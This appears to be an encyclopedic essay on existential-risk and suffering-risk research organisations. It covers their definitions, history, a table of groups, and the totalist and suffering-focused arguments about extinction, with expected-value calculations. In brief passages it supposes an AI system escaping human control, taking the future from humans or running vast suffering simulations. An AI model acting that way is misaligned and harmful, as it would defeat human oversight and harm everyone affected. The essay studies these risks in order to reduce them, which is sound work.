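# Existential-risk and suffering-risk research organisations: history, priorities and influence

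## What these organisations are and what they try to prevent

Existential-risk organisations are research groups that study how humanity could go extinct, or permanently lose most of its potential, and how to make either outcome less likely. A smaller set of groups studies suffering risks, or s-risks, which are ways the future could contain suffering on a vast scale. The oldest of all these groups was founded in 2000. Several developed in or near Oxford, Cambridge, London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and most have stayed small. Their subjects include nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes, though much of their work is now on artificial intelligence.

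The groups overlap in methods, donors and staff, but they disagree about which futures would be worst, and their definitions of terms reflect this.

### Three kinds of risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in Baumann, 2017, *S-risk FAQ*). This definition covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose most of humanity's potential. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The donors' page for the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* limits it to threats to the existence of the whole species, which excludes, for example, a permanent dictatorship.

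A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation rebuilt itself. Usage of the term varies. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025) covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids, including harms from which humanity might well recover. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, works on events that could significantly harm or destroy global civilisation. Its director, Seth Baum, told effective altruists that the institute concentrates on catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, and acknowledged that this comes close to what others mean by existential risk (Baum, 2015).

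Researchers at both main suffering-focused groups quote David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to expected future suffering. Baumann also gives a second definition that uses the past for comparison, describing suffering on an astronomical scale that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. His examples include a malevolent dictator with advanced technology, an AI system that runs huge numbers of simulations containing sentient beings, and settlers who spread wildlife, and its suffering, to other planets.

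A probability for "s-risks" means little unless its author has fixed the definition, because the same future can count under one definition and not another. Suppose the future holds a million times as many lives as Earth's past, each with on average a thousandth of the suffering. The total would be a thousand times all past suffering, which is astronomical by the second definition even though nearly everyone lived well. By Althaus and Gloor's definition, it would count only if it were large compared with the suffering expected anyway. Many people who talk about s-risks mean something stricter still, outcomes worse than extinction. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *S-risks*, thinks it quite possible that the future will hold vastly more suffering than the past, but guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself.

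Three imagined futures show how the terms overlap.

If every human being died painlessly in a single night, and no other intelligent species or machine ever took humanity's place, that would be both an existential and a global catastrophe. It would not be an s-risk, because it would cause no suffering and leave nobody behind to suffer. Baumann gives an empty universe as an example of an existential risk that is not an s-risk.

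In a surviving but stagnant world, a world government takes power and keeps it for as long as the Earth is habitable. People are fed and fairly content, but the regime forbids new science and open moral argument, and nobody ever leaves the planet. This is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, even if nobody dies, but not by the narrower Cambridge definition. It is also a global catastrophe if a nuclear war left the regime in charge, though the term fits badly if the regime took over gradually and without bloodshed. The scenario involves too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

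Human civilisation could spread across many star systems and its citizens could flourish while its economy runs on trillions of digital minds that suffer intensely. Philosophers dispute whether digital minds could suffer at all. In this future a suffering risk (s-risk) has come true, but a definition of global catastrophe based only on harm to human civilisation would exclude it, because that civilisation is unharmed. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's "potential" means, and Baumann sets out two readings. If potential means humanity's power to survive, grow and achieve its ends, this civilisation has fulfilled it, and some s-risks are not existential risks. If potential means a future without severe suffering, humanity has lost it, and every s-risk is an existential risk by definition. Baumann's example of uncontrolled AI is both kinds of risk under either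 reading, because machines take control of the future from humans and also cause suffering on a huge scale.

### The ideas behind the research

Expected value is a way of comparing choices whose results are uncertain. To calculate it, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. A programme with one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives has an expected value of 1,000 lives, twice that of a programme certain to save 500. For the same reason, a small change in the probability of an enormous outcome can matter a great deal, so researchers in this field spend years on events they think unlikely.

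Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* separates the moral claim that the very many beings who may live in the future matter from the practical claim that people today can predictably help them. Strong longtermism is the view that the long-run future should be the first priority in the most important choices people face today.

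These organisations draw much of their staff and money from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways to do the most good. The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the two suffering-focused groups, began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend them to pursue. Researchers who fear that a system more capable than humans could escape control and kill everyone see alignment as central to preventing extinction. Alignment is less closely connected with s-risks. DiGiovanni judges that solving it seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent them. One reason it may not be sufficient is that a perfectly obedient system would also obey a cruel owner.

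Two ethical positions recur throughout the field. Totalism holds that an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives makes it better. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering.

Which risk a person should work on depends on both their ethics and their forecast of the future. Baumann describes a scheme by Althaus that separates the two. The normative ratio is how much happiness it would take to make up for a unit of suffering. The expected ratio is how much suffering a person expects in the future for each unit of happiness. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the expected future is bad on balance. For example, someone might think that one unit of suffering outweighs ten of happiness and expect one unit of suffering for every twenty of happiness. The product is 10 × 1/20, or 0.5, so the future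 looks worth protecting. A second person with the same forecast but a normative ratio of 100 gets 5. The higher the product, the stronger the case for working on s-risks instead of extinction. The ratios are hard to estimate, however, because, as Baumann points out, it is unclear how anyone could measure happiness and suffering on a common scale.

### The organisations

Four kinds of organisation work on these problems, and outsiders often confuse them. Research institutes produce papers, reports and advice. Funders pay for the research. Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures among those that support suffering-focused work. Campaign groups press governments and the public for measures such as a halt to AI development. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ safety researchers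 who study some of the same dangers, but the companies also build and sell the AI systems involved.

Several organisations do more than one kind of work. The Future of Life Institute describes its work in *Our mission* as policy advocacy, public outreach, grantmaking and support for research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, the first organisation to work on alignment as a technical problem, has moved from research towards advocacy. In a 2024 plan discussed on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, its leaders expected to put policy and communications above research. In its account of its own history, MIRI says its staff now believe that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until the alignment problem is solved. The Center on Long-Term Risk both conducts research and makes grants.

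Seven of the nine organisations in the table were active in the second half of 2026. The other two were at Oxford University. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, closed in April 2024 after years of friction with its faculty, and the Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025.

The other organisations also appear to be active, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. MIRI updated a memo on Chinese attitudes to AI governance on 13 October 2026, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* includes an update from the same month. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, the philosopher Huw Price, the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn and the cosmologist Martin Rees founded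 it in 2012. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute ended 2024 with its smallest team ever, according to its annual letter in *New Website At gcri.org*, but Baum and four colleagues published a long report on militaries and catastrophic risk in August 2026.

Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. The organisation's *Team* page includes part-time workers and advisers, and credits Vinding with a new book in 2026. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risk research.

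Two organisations have used the name Forethought. The Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research ran from 2018 to 2024, according to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation*. The current Forethought started in mid-2024 as a new team, with some operational help from the old foundation. The philosopher William MacAskill was involved in both, as Forethought explained at its launch.

| Organisation | Founded | Status in late 2026 | Main concern |
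|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Active | Human extinction from superintelligent AI |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | 2005 | Closed April 2024 | Large questions about humanity's future, including existential risk |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | 2011 | Active, very small | Events that could badly harm or destroy civilisation |
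| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | 2012 | Active, within a larger Cambridge institute | Human extinction and the collapse of civilisation |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | 2013 | Active | S-risks from advanced AI |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | 2014 | Active | Extreme risks from powerful technologies, AI above all |
| Global Priorities Institute (GPI) | 2018 | Closed July 2025 | Academic research on how to do the most good |
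| Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) | 2020 | Active | S-risks of all kinds, and suffering-focused ethics |
| Forethought | 2024 | Active | The transition to a world with superintelligent AI |

Many staff of existential-risk groups are not totalists, although the column of main concerns may suggest that each organisation has an official ethics, with totalists at these groups and their opponents at the other two. Someone can want to prevent a disaster that would kill everyone now alive without counting unborn happy people as a gain. Publications are indirect evidence of what people believe, but they show a good deal of disagreement. At the Global Priorities Institute, David Thorstad wrote a paper with the subtitle "A Challenge To The Astronomical Value Of Existential Risk Mitigation", and Andreas Mogensen wrote one on the weight of suffering. Their colleague Elliott Thornley raised problems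 for person-affecting views, rivals of totalism on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody in particular.

Forethought's founders promised their researchers that there would be no "party line", and they talk about allowing for moral uncertainty when asking what a good future would be. Baum has argued since 2015 that people who want to reduce catastrophic risk should appeal to decision-makers' actual concerns rather than to theories about the far future, and Baum (2026) describes recent work on democracy, corruption and citizens' organising. This advice is about how to persuade people, so it doesn't show what Baum thinks future lives are worth.

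The suffering-focused groups are more uniform, because they chose their staff and projects around an ethical aim. Even so, the Center on Long-Term Risk's staff describe their priority on suffering as part of a "commonsensical value pluralism", and the Center for Reducing Suffering argues for cooperation in *About us* on the grounds that virtually everyone wants to avoid the worst futures, whatever else they value.

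## Why totalist ethics gives priority to preventing extinction

If humanity died out this century, about eight billion people would lose the rest of their lives. A totalist also counts the loss of all the happy lives that future people would have lived. That second loss could be vastly larger, and the philosophical dispute over extinction is mostly about how much larger it is and whether it counts at all.

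### From the size of the future to a priority

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, holds about 10¹³ stars, and that an advanced civilisation could perform 10⁴² computer operations a second with the power of each. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still over ten trillion potential lives a second.

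Bostrom concluded from these figures that ensuring settlement happens at all matters far more than hurrying it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use the term "astronomical waste" for the loss from failing to expand at all.

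In a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom argued that the case for giving priority to preventing extinction doesn't depend on space travel. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then saves a hundred million lives in expectation. Another example in the paper assumes a 1% chance of 10⁵² lives and a risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰, which Bostrom valued at 10²⁰ lives. A reader who reworked the sum in *Help me understand this expected value calculation* couldn't make sense of it, and the inputs actually give 10³⁰. Bostrom's figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but the conclusion is the same with either number, so the argument depends little on precise estimates.

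The argument needs six premises:

1. An outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, whenever that wellbeing occurs.
2. Future lives will be good on average.
3. If humanity avoids extinction in the near future, the expected number of later lives is vast.
4. Extinction is permanent.
5. People today can make extinction at least slightly less likely.
6. The best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

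Critics have attacked nearly all of them. Suffering-focused writers, for instance, question the first two because they doubt that happiness can make up for severe suffering.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) made the argument more exact in *The case for strong longtermism*. They argue that in decisions such as how to spend charitable money or which career to choose, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They count the far future as starting about a century from now. Their benchmark for near-term good is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 would achieve against three threats, using three estimates of the expected number of future people. The lowest assumes that humanity stays on Earth and never creates digital minds.

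| Expected lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

In the last column, only AI safety beats bednets, and it has the weakest evidence of the three. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is cautious compared with the 5% median in a survey of AI researchers. They also assume that $1 billion, carefully spent, would prevent 1% of such catastrophes, but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. Their figures also describe the field as it was in 2021, when it was tiny and the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it.

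The argument so far only concerns which outcomes are best. To show what people ought to do, Greaves and MacAskill add that when the stakes are very high, no serious moral rule stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, one ought to choose something close to the best option. Some philosophers object that tiny expected benefits to each of a huge number of people cannot add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, whose service would make almost no difference to any other single person. They concede in a footnote that the comparison may fail, because the soldier isn't giving up a chance to save many identified people.

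Strong longtermism does not by itself give priority to preventing extinction, and *Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) argues for also improving the futures in which humanity survives.

### What a safer century is worth

All of these calculations multiply a change in probability by a number of future lives, and that number depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. Thorstad (2023) explores this in *High risk, low reward*, using a model from the philosopher Toby Ord.

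Let *v* be the value of a century of human life, and let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, the same for ever. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through this one and the next with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is a geometric series:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

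Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives the century, it gains the century itself, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The cut raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its expected value is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If *r* = 20% and *f* = 1%, risk this century falls from 20% to 19.8%. Surviving the century is worth 5*v*, so the expected value of the future rises from 0.8 × 5*v* = 4*v* to 0.802 × 5*v* = 4.01*v*, a gain of 0.01*v*. If a century holds ten billion lives, that gain equals a hundred million lives. But even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, and smaller cuts gain proportionally less. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth a hundredth of a life.

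In this model, the value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on the level of risk, *r*. A higher *r* means more danger to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the cut is instead a fixed number of percentage points, a higher *r* makes the work less valuable. Removing one percentage point is worth *v* when the risk is 1%, but only 0.05*v* when it is 20%.

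Thorstad tests whether other assumptions would restore the astronomical figure. If centuries grow in value so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the 1% cut is worth 0.05*v* at a 20% risk. If the tenth is worth a hundred times as much, the cut is worth 0.45*v*. Cutting the risk in every future century by 10% adds five-ninths of *v*. But if value grows exponentially, with each century worth at least 1.25 times the last, the future has infinite value even at a 20% risk. Thorstad finds endless exponential growth implausible, since income growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars per person within 110 centuries.

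### If the danger passes

Assuming that the risk will later fall sharply changes the model's results far more than these changes do. Many people who think the risk is high now also think that humanity is in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", and will be much safer if it survives it.

If the risk is still 20% this century but falls to 0.01% in every later century, the future after this century is worth 9,999*v*. Adding this century makes survival worth 10,000*v*. The same 1% cut still raises the chance of survival by 0.002, so the gain is 0.002 × 10,000*v*, or 20*v*, which is 2,000 times the earlier answer. All of the increase comes from the greater expected value of the future after this century, so the astronomical case depends on a fall in risk.

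The risk also has to fall soon. The table applies Thorstad's formula to the 1% cut, assuming a risk of 20% per century until the danger passes.

| Centuries until the danger passes | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*v* | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| 2 | 0.16*v* | 1.6*v* | 16*v* |
| 5 | 0.09*v* | 0.83*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 10 | 0.04*v* | 0.28*v* | 2.7*v* |
| 20 | 0.01*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.3*v* |
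| 50 | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser as well as more powerful, and that risk will fall as a result. Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would reduce risk so steeply. He takes a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the best plan is to move workers and research into safety until risk approaches zero. Thorstad replies that the most feared dangers, rogue AI and engineered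 pathogens, come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to direct one towards it. And the model describes what a society should do, whereas real governments have a strong incentive to let others pay for global safety.

Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for total existential risk this century. Settlements on Mars might not protect against a hostile superintelligence, which could presumably reach them.

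In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is a large gap, because his critics rely on that possibility.

### Mistakes or modelling choices

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines published estimates, beginning with Bostrom's, which is based on a billion years of human life on Earth. He argues that reducing the risk of ever going extinct over that time by 10⁻⁸ is a larger change than it sounds. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists think it is now. Thorstad adds that people today have little control over risks a million centuries away.

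Ord replied in the EA Forum's discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the intervention doesn't have to cause this fall in risk. Bostrom's estimate requires only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk will fall that far for any reason. Ord pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so very low rates of extinction do occur.

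Thorstad also objects that estimates for one danger ignore all the others. Humanity might survive a pandemic only to die in a nuclear war. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1%, and one of their methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Assuming a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, Thorstad calculates a cost of $7,100 to $20,000 per year of life saved. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, he gets $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. These results depend heavily on the 20% assumption. If the total risk is 1% and the reduction is permanent, the original estimate of $18 to $50 still holds.

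Ord accepts that if extinction risk stays high, the expected benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large". He considers the assumption that risk will stay high more contentious than Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that humanity will last about as long as a typical species. Another commenter asked why, and called this the main point of disagreement. Ord and Thorstad do agree that once the risk has fallen, later generations would have to keep it low, and that this is hard to arrange.

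The last charge is that longtermists often calculate how many people a planet or galaxy could support, but people may not choose to have that many children. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. In MacAskill's scenario, ten billion people at a time live on Earth for 500 million years, for a total of 50 quadrillion. Thorstad leaves out digital minds, which account for the largest numbers in the literature and need not follow human birth rates. Ord agrees that estimates should include the possibility of permanent population decline, but expects this to change the average very little, because the average depends mostly on rare futures with enormous populations.

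In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) gives the same reply to all three charges. If there is only a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and only a 10% chance that humanity, once saved from one disaster, escapes the others until risk falls that low, then prevention is a hundred times less valuable. That reduction hardly matters if the starting figure was 10³⁰ lives or more.

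This arithmetic is correct. In the worked example, someone who thinks there is only a 1% chance that risk will fall, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20% for ever, should value the 1% cut at about 0.21*v*, which is 21 times its value without any fall. But about 95% of that value comes from a scenario that this person thinks is 99% likely to be false. Thorstad's criticisms mostly make the astronomical case depend on less and less probable futures, rather than refute it. Ord suggested in the forum discussion that a better criticism would accept the expected values as roughly right and question whether people should act on them.

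### The case without future generations

Governments may not need totalist ethics to justify spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies this spending.

The method puts a price on small changes in people's own risk of death. If each person in a country of 300 million would pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in 10,000, a programme that did this for everyone would be worth $300 billion to them, without counting any value for people not yet born. Such programmes could be very good value if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near what the pessimists think.

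Shulman and Thornley think the cost-benefit argument is a better one to put to a democracy than the longtermist argument, which implies that society should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Voters have not agreed to such sacrifices and probably never would. Beyond the spending that cost-benefit analysis justifies, Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend whatever more citizens are willing to pay for altruistic reasons, such as concern for their descendants.

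The cost-benefit argument gives hardly any reason to prefer a war that kills 99% of people to one that kills everybody, although for a totalist nearly all the value at stake lies in the difference between the two. A shelter that kept a few thousand people alive to rebuild civilisation could be the most valuable project in the world on totalist assumptions, yet offer almost nothing to the average taxpayer. The cost-benefit argument also can't show that preventing extinction should come before other good causes, since a programme can pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money.

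### Lives that may never begin

Person-affecting views challenge the totalist premise. If everybody died tonight, the people who would have been born next century would not be worse off, because they would never exist. Extinction would still be terrible for those who died, but on these views a missing happy life is not in itself a loss to anyone. This fits much ordinary moral thinking, since few people believe that a couple wrong anyone by deciding not to have a happy child.

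In 2003, Bostrom considered how a person-affecting utilitarian should view extinction. Sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of about six billion people, which makes it a problem in the same range as poverty and disease, very important but not overriding. Bostrom added that if there is even a 1% chance that some people now alive could live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, the stakes for them may be astronomical too. A person-affecting utilitarian would then care about speed as well as safety, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives miss out. A totalist should always choose safety when the two conflict.

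The best argument against person-affecting views comes from cases in which our choices determine which people will exist. A serious climate policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes who is alive. If governments do nothing, the people of 2200 may live badly, but a better policy would not have improved most of their lives, because they would not have been born. On the strictest person-affecting views, neither future is better than the other. Greaves and MacAskill consider this a reason to reject those views.

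More flexible versions avoid the problem by comparing the wellbeing of one population with that of another, even when their members differ. This lets their supporters condemn a ruined climate without treating extinction as the loss of trillions of lives. Greaves and MacAskill therefore don't base their whole case on extinction. These views also favour preventing an AI system or a dictator from taking permanent control of a large future population. Many people who aren't totalists can thus still accept strong longtermism, but without the totalist's reason for putting extinction first.

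### Small chances of enormous value

Suppose someone can either save a thousand lives for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to be willing to give up any sure good for a small enough chance of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case, along with their cost-effectiveness figures and cluelessness about long-run effects.

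They defend the gamble with an argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The argument starts with a certain benefit and moves through a series of gambles, each with a very slightly smaller chance of winning and a much larger prize. Each step looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the chance is minute and the prize gigantic. Anyone who refuses the last gamble, and whose preferences are consistent from step to step, must have rejected an earlier step at which no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in the odds. Beckstead and Thomas show that this kind of timidity leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes a choice depend on distant events that it cannot affect.

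Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities are not so small. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They are less confident that the argument applies to individual donors. At the same rate, a $10,000 gift has a one in ten billion chance of averting a catastrophe, and it is hard to find an everyday precaution that people take at such low odds.

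The comparison with helmets also leaves out that averting a catastrophe has astronomical value only if an enormous future follows. Greaves and MacAskill note that a 0.01% credence in humanity filling the Milky Way would by itself contribute 10³² expected lives. With that credence and a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, even the billion-dollar programme has only one chance in a billion of producing the outcome that supplies most of its value. Their main defence is the last column of their table, where humanity never leaves Earth and AI safety still beats bednets by 4,000 to one. That result depends on $1 billion buying as much safety as they guess, and on Earth staying safe enough for a hundred trillion more people to live on it.

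## Why suffering-focused ethics gives priority to the worst futures

For a totalist, an empty universe is an enormous loss because of all the happy lives it will never contain. People with suffering-focused views think it is a smaller loss, or none at all. They worry more about futures in which humanity survives and causes suffering on a scale unprecedented on Earth. Several different moral theories lead to this priority, and an objection that defeats one often does not affect the others.

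### A family of views

Negative utilitarianism is the best known and most extreme of these theories. It usually requires people to minimise total suffering and gives happiness no weight of its own. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to replace the utilitarian formula "Maximise happiness" with "Minimise suffering" (Fricke 2002, *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*). The Swedish philosopher Simon Knutsson has collected later statements of similar views. J. W. N. Watkins claimed to be a "sort of negative utilitarian", Clark Wolf defended a version for decisions about population, and Thomas Metzinger proposed a "principle of negative utilitarianism".

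On lexical views, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The name comes from how dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Happiness can still count, but only when choosing between outcomes that are equally good at avoiding extreme suffering. Magnus Vinding defends such views in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*. He cites Edmund Gurney, Joseph Mendola, Richard Ryder and Jonathan Leighton, who also deny that enough minor pains add up to torture.

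Andreas Mogensen's paper on the weight of suffering shows that lexical views are harder to avoid than they seem. The first main premise of the argument is that enough lives slightly worse than nothing would cancel the value of any happy population, however large. The second is that some populations of utterly wretched lives are worse than any number of lives only slightly worse than nothing. Together, these premises imply that the wretched lives outweigh any happy population. Mogensen doesn't claim that people should accept this conclusion, but uses the argument to explore what they must give up to reject it.

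On a milder view, happiness can outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. Knutsson and Vinding call such views "weak negative" in their introduction to suffering-focused ethics. Jamie Mayerfeld and Thomas Hurka both defend an asymmetry of this sort. Hurka thinks that pain is a greater evil than equally intense pleasure is a good, but he still calls negative utilitarianism absurd, because it implies that creating nothing is better than creating billions of ecstatically happy people if one of them would briefly have a toothache.

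Lukas Gloor's theory of tranquilism holds that an experience is bad to the extent that the person having it craves for it to be different. An experience without craving is already as good as it can be, whether the person is in ecstasy or just calm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Does Suffering-Focused Ethics Valorize the Void?* groups Gloor's theory with those of Teo Ajantaival as "minimalist", because in all of them wellbeing is the absence of bad things. The theories draw on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas of serenity.

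The procreation asymmetry holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse, while adding a happy one doesn't make it better. Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", and Johann Frick has defended the asymmetry at length. Unlike negative utilitarianism, it allows happiness to outweigh suffering for people who will exist anyway. It denies only that the happiness of extra people can make up for the misery of others.

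People can also reach the same priorities without any asymmetry in their values. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord (2013) rejects every theoretical form of negative utilitarianism but finds it "perfectly reasonable" for a classical utilitarian to believe that relieving suffering is often a more effective way to do good than promoting happiness.

### When bads outweigh goods

Gloor's argument for working on the worst futures does not depend on any one of these theories. Gloor calls a view "downside-focused" if acting on it, given what we know about the world, mainly means making bad things less likely. Whether a view is downside-focused therefore depends on facts as well as values, so the label would also apply to the view of a classical utilitarian who expected a dreadful future.

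The argument starts from the premise that the future could contain far more suffering than the present. Suppose there is a 10% chance that life on Earth carries on as it is, and a 10% chance that civilisation spreads through space and fills it with misery. If the first future contains one unit of suffering and the second contains a million, turning the first into a paradise would prevent 0.1 units in expectation, while lowering the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent 10,000. Someone who cares mainly about suffering should therefore put far more effort into avoiding a terrible future than into perfecting a fairly good one.

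This comparison leaves open whether avoiding terrible futures matters more than ensuring there is a future at all. The answer depends on how heavily bads weigh against goods and how much of each the future is likely to hold, which are the two ratios in a scheme by Althaus that Baumann describes.

Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 99% chance of a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and a 1% chance of one with 1,000 units of suffering and no happiness. Extinction counts as zero. Expected happiness is 0.99 × 100 = 99, and expected suffering is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99. If the two have equal weight, survival is worth 99 − 10.99, or about +88. If suffering has ten times the weight, survival is worth 99 − 109.9, or about −11. Survival becomes worse than extinction when suffering has more than about nine times the weight of happiness. Two people can therefore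 agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether survival is better than extinction.

The answer also depends heavily on how likely the bad future is.

| Chance of the bad future | Value of survival, equal weights | Value of survival, tenfold weight on suffering | Weight at which survival is worth zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +98 | +80 | 50 |
| 1% | +88 | −11 | 9 |
| 2% | +77 | −112 | 4.7 |
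| 10% | −11 | −919 | 0.9 |

In the 1% case, about nine-tenths of the expected suffering comes from the one unlikely scenario, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance of such a future from a 0.1% chance. The suffering-focused case therefore depends on rare, extreme outcomes, much as the totalist case does. Lexical views depend on them even more. If the bad future contains suffering that nothing can outweigh, any increase in its probability, however small, takes priority over every gain in happiness.

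Gloor guesses that a view clearly gives priority to the worst futures only if it treats preventing extreme suffering as perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as important as creating the best kind of happiness. At lower weights, the right priority depends on details.

People can work on s-risks without thinking survival is bad. In the example, if humanity survives, cutting the chance of the bad future from 1% to 0.9%, with the good future becoming more likely by the same amount, is worth about +1.1 at equal weights and +10 at the tenfold weight. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth +0.9 at equal weights but −0.1 at the tenfold weight. People who disagree about whether survival is good can therefore still agree on reducing the chance of the bad future.

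### How vast suffering could come about

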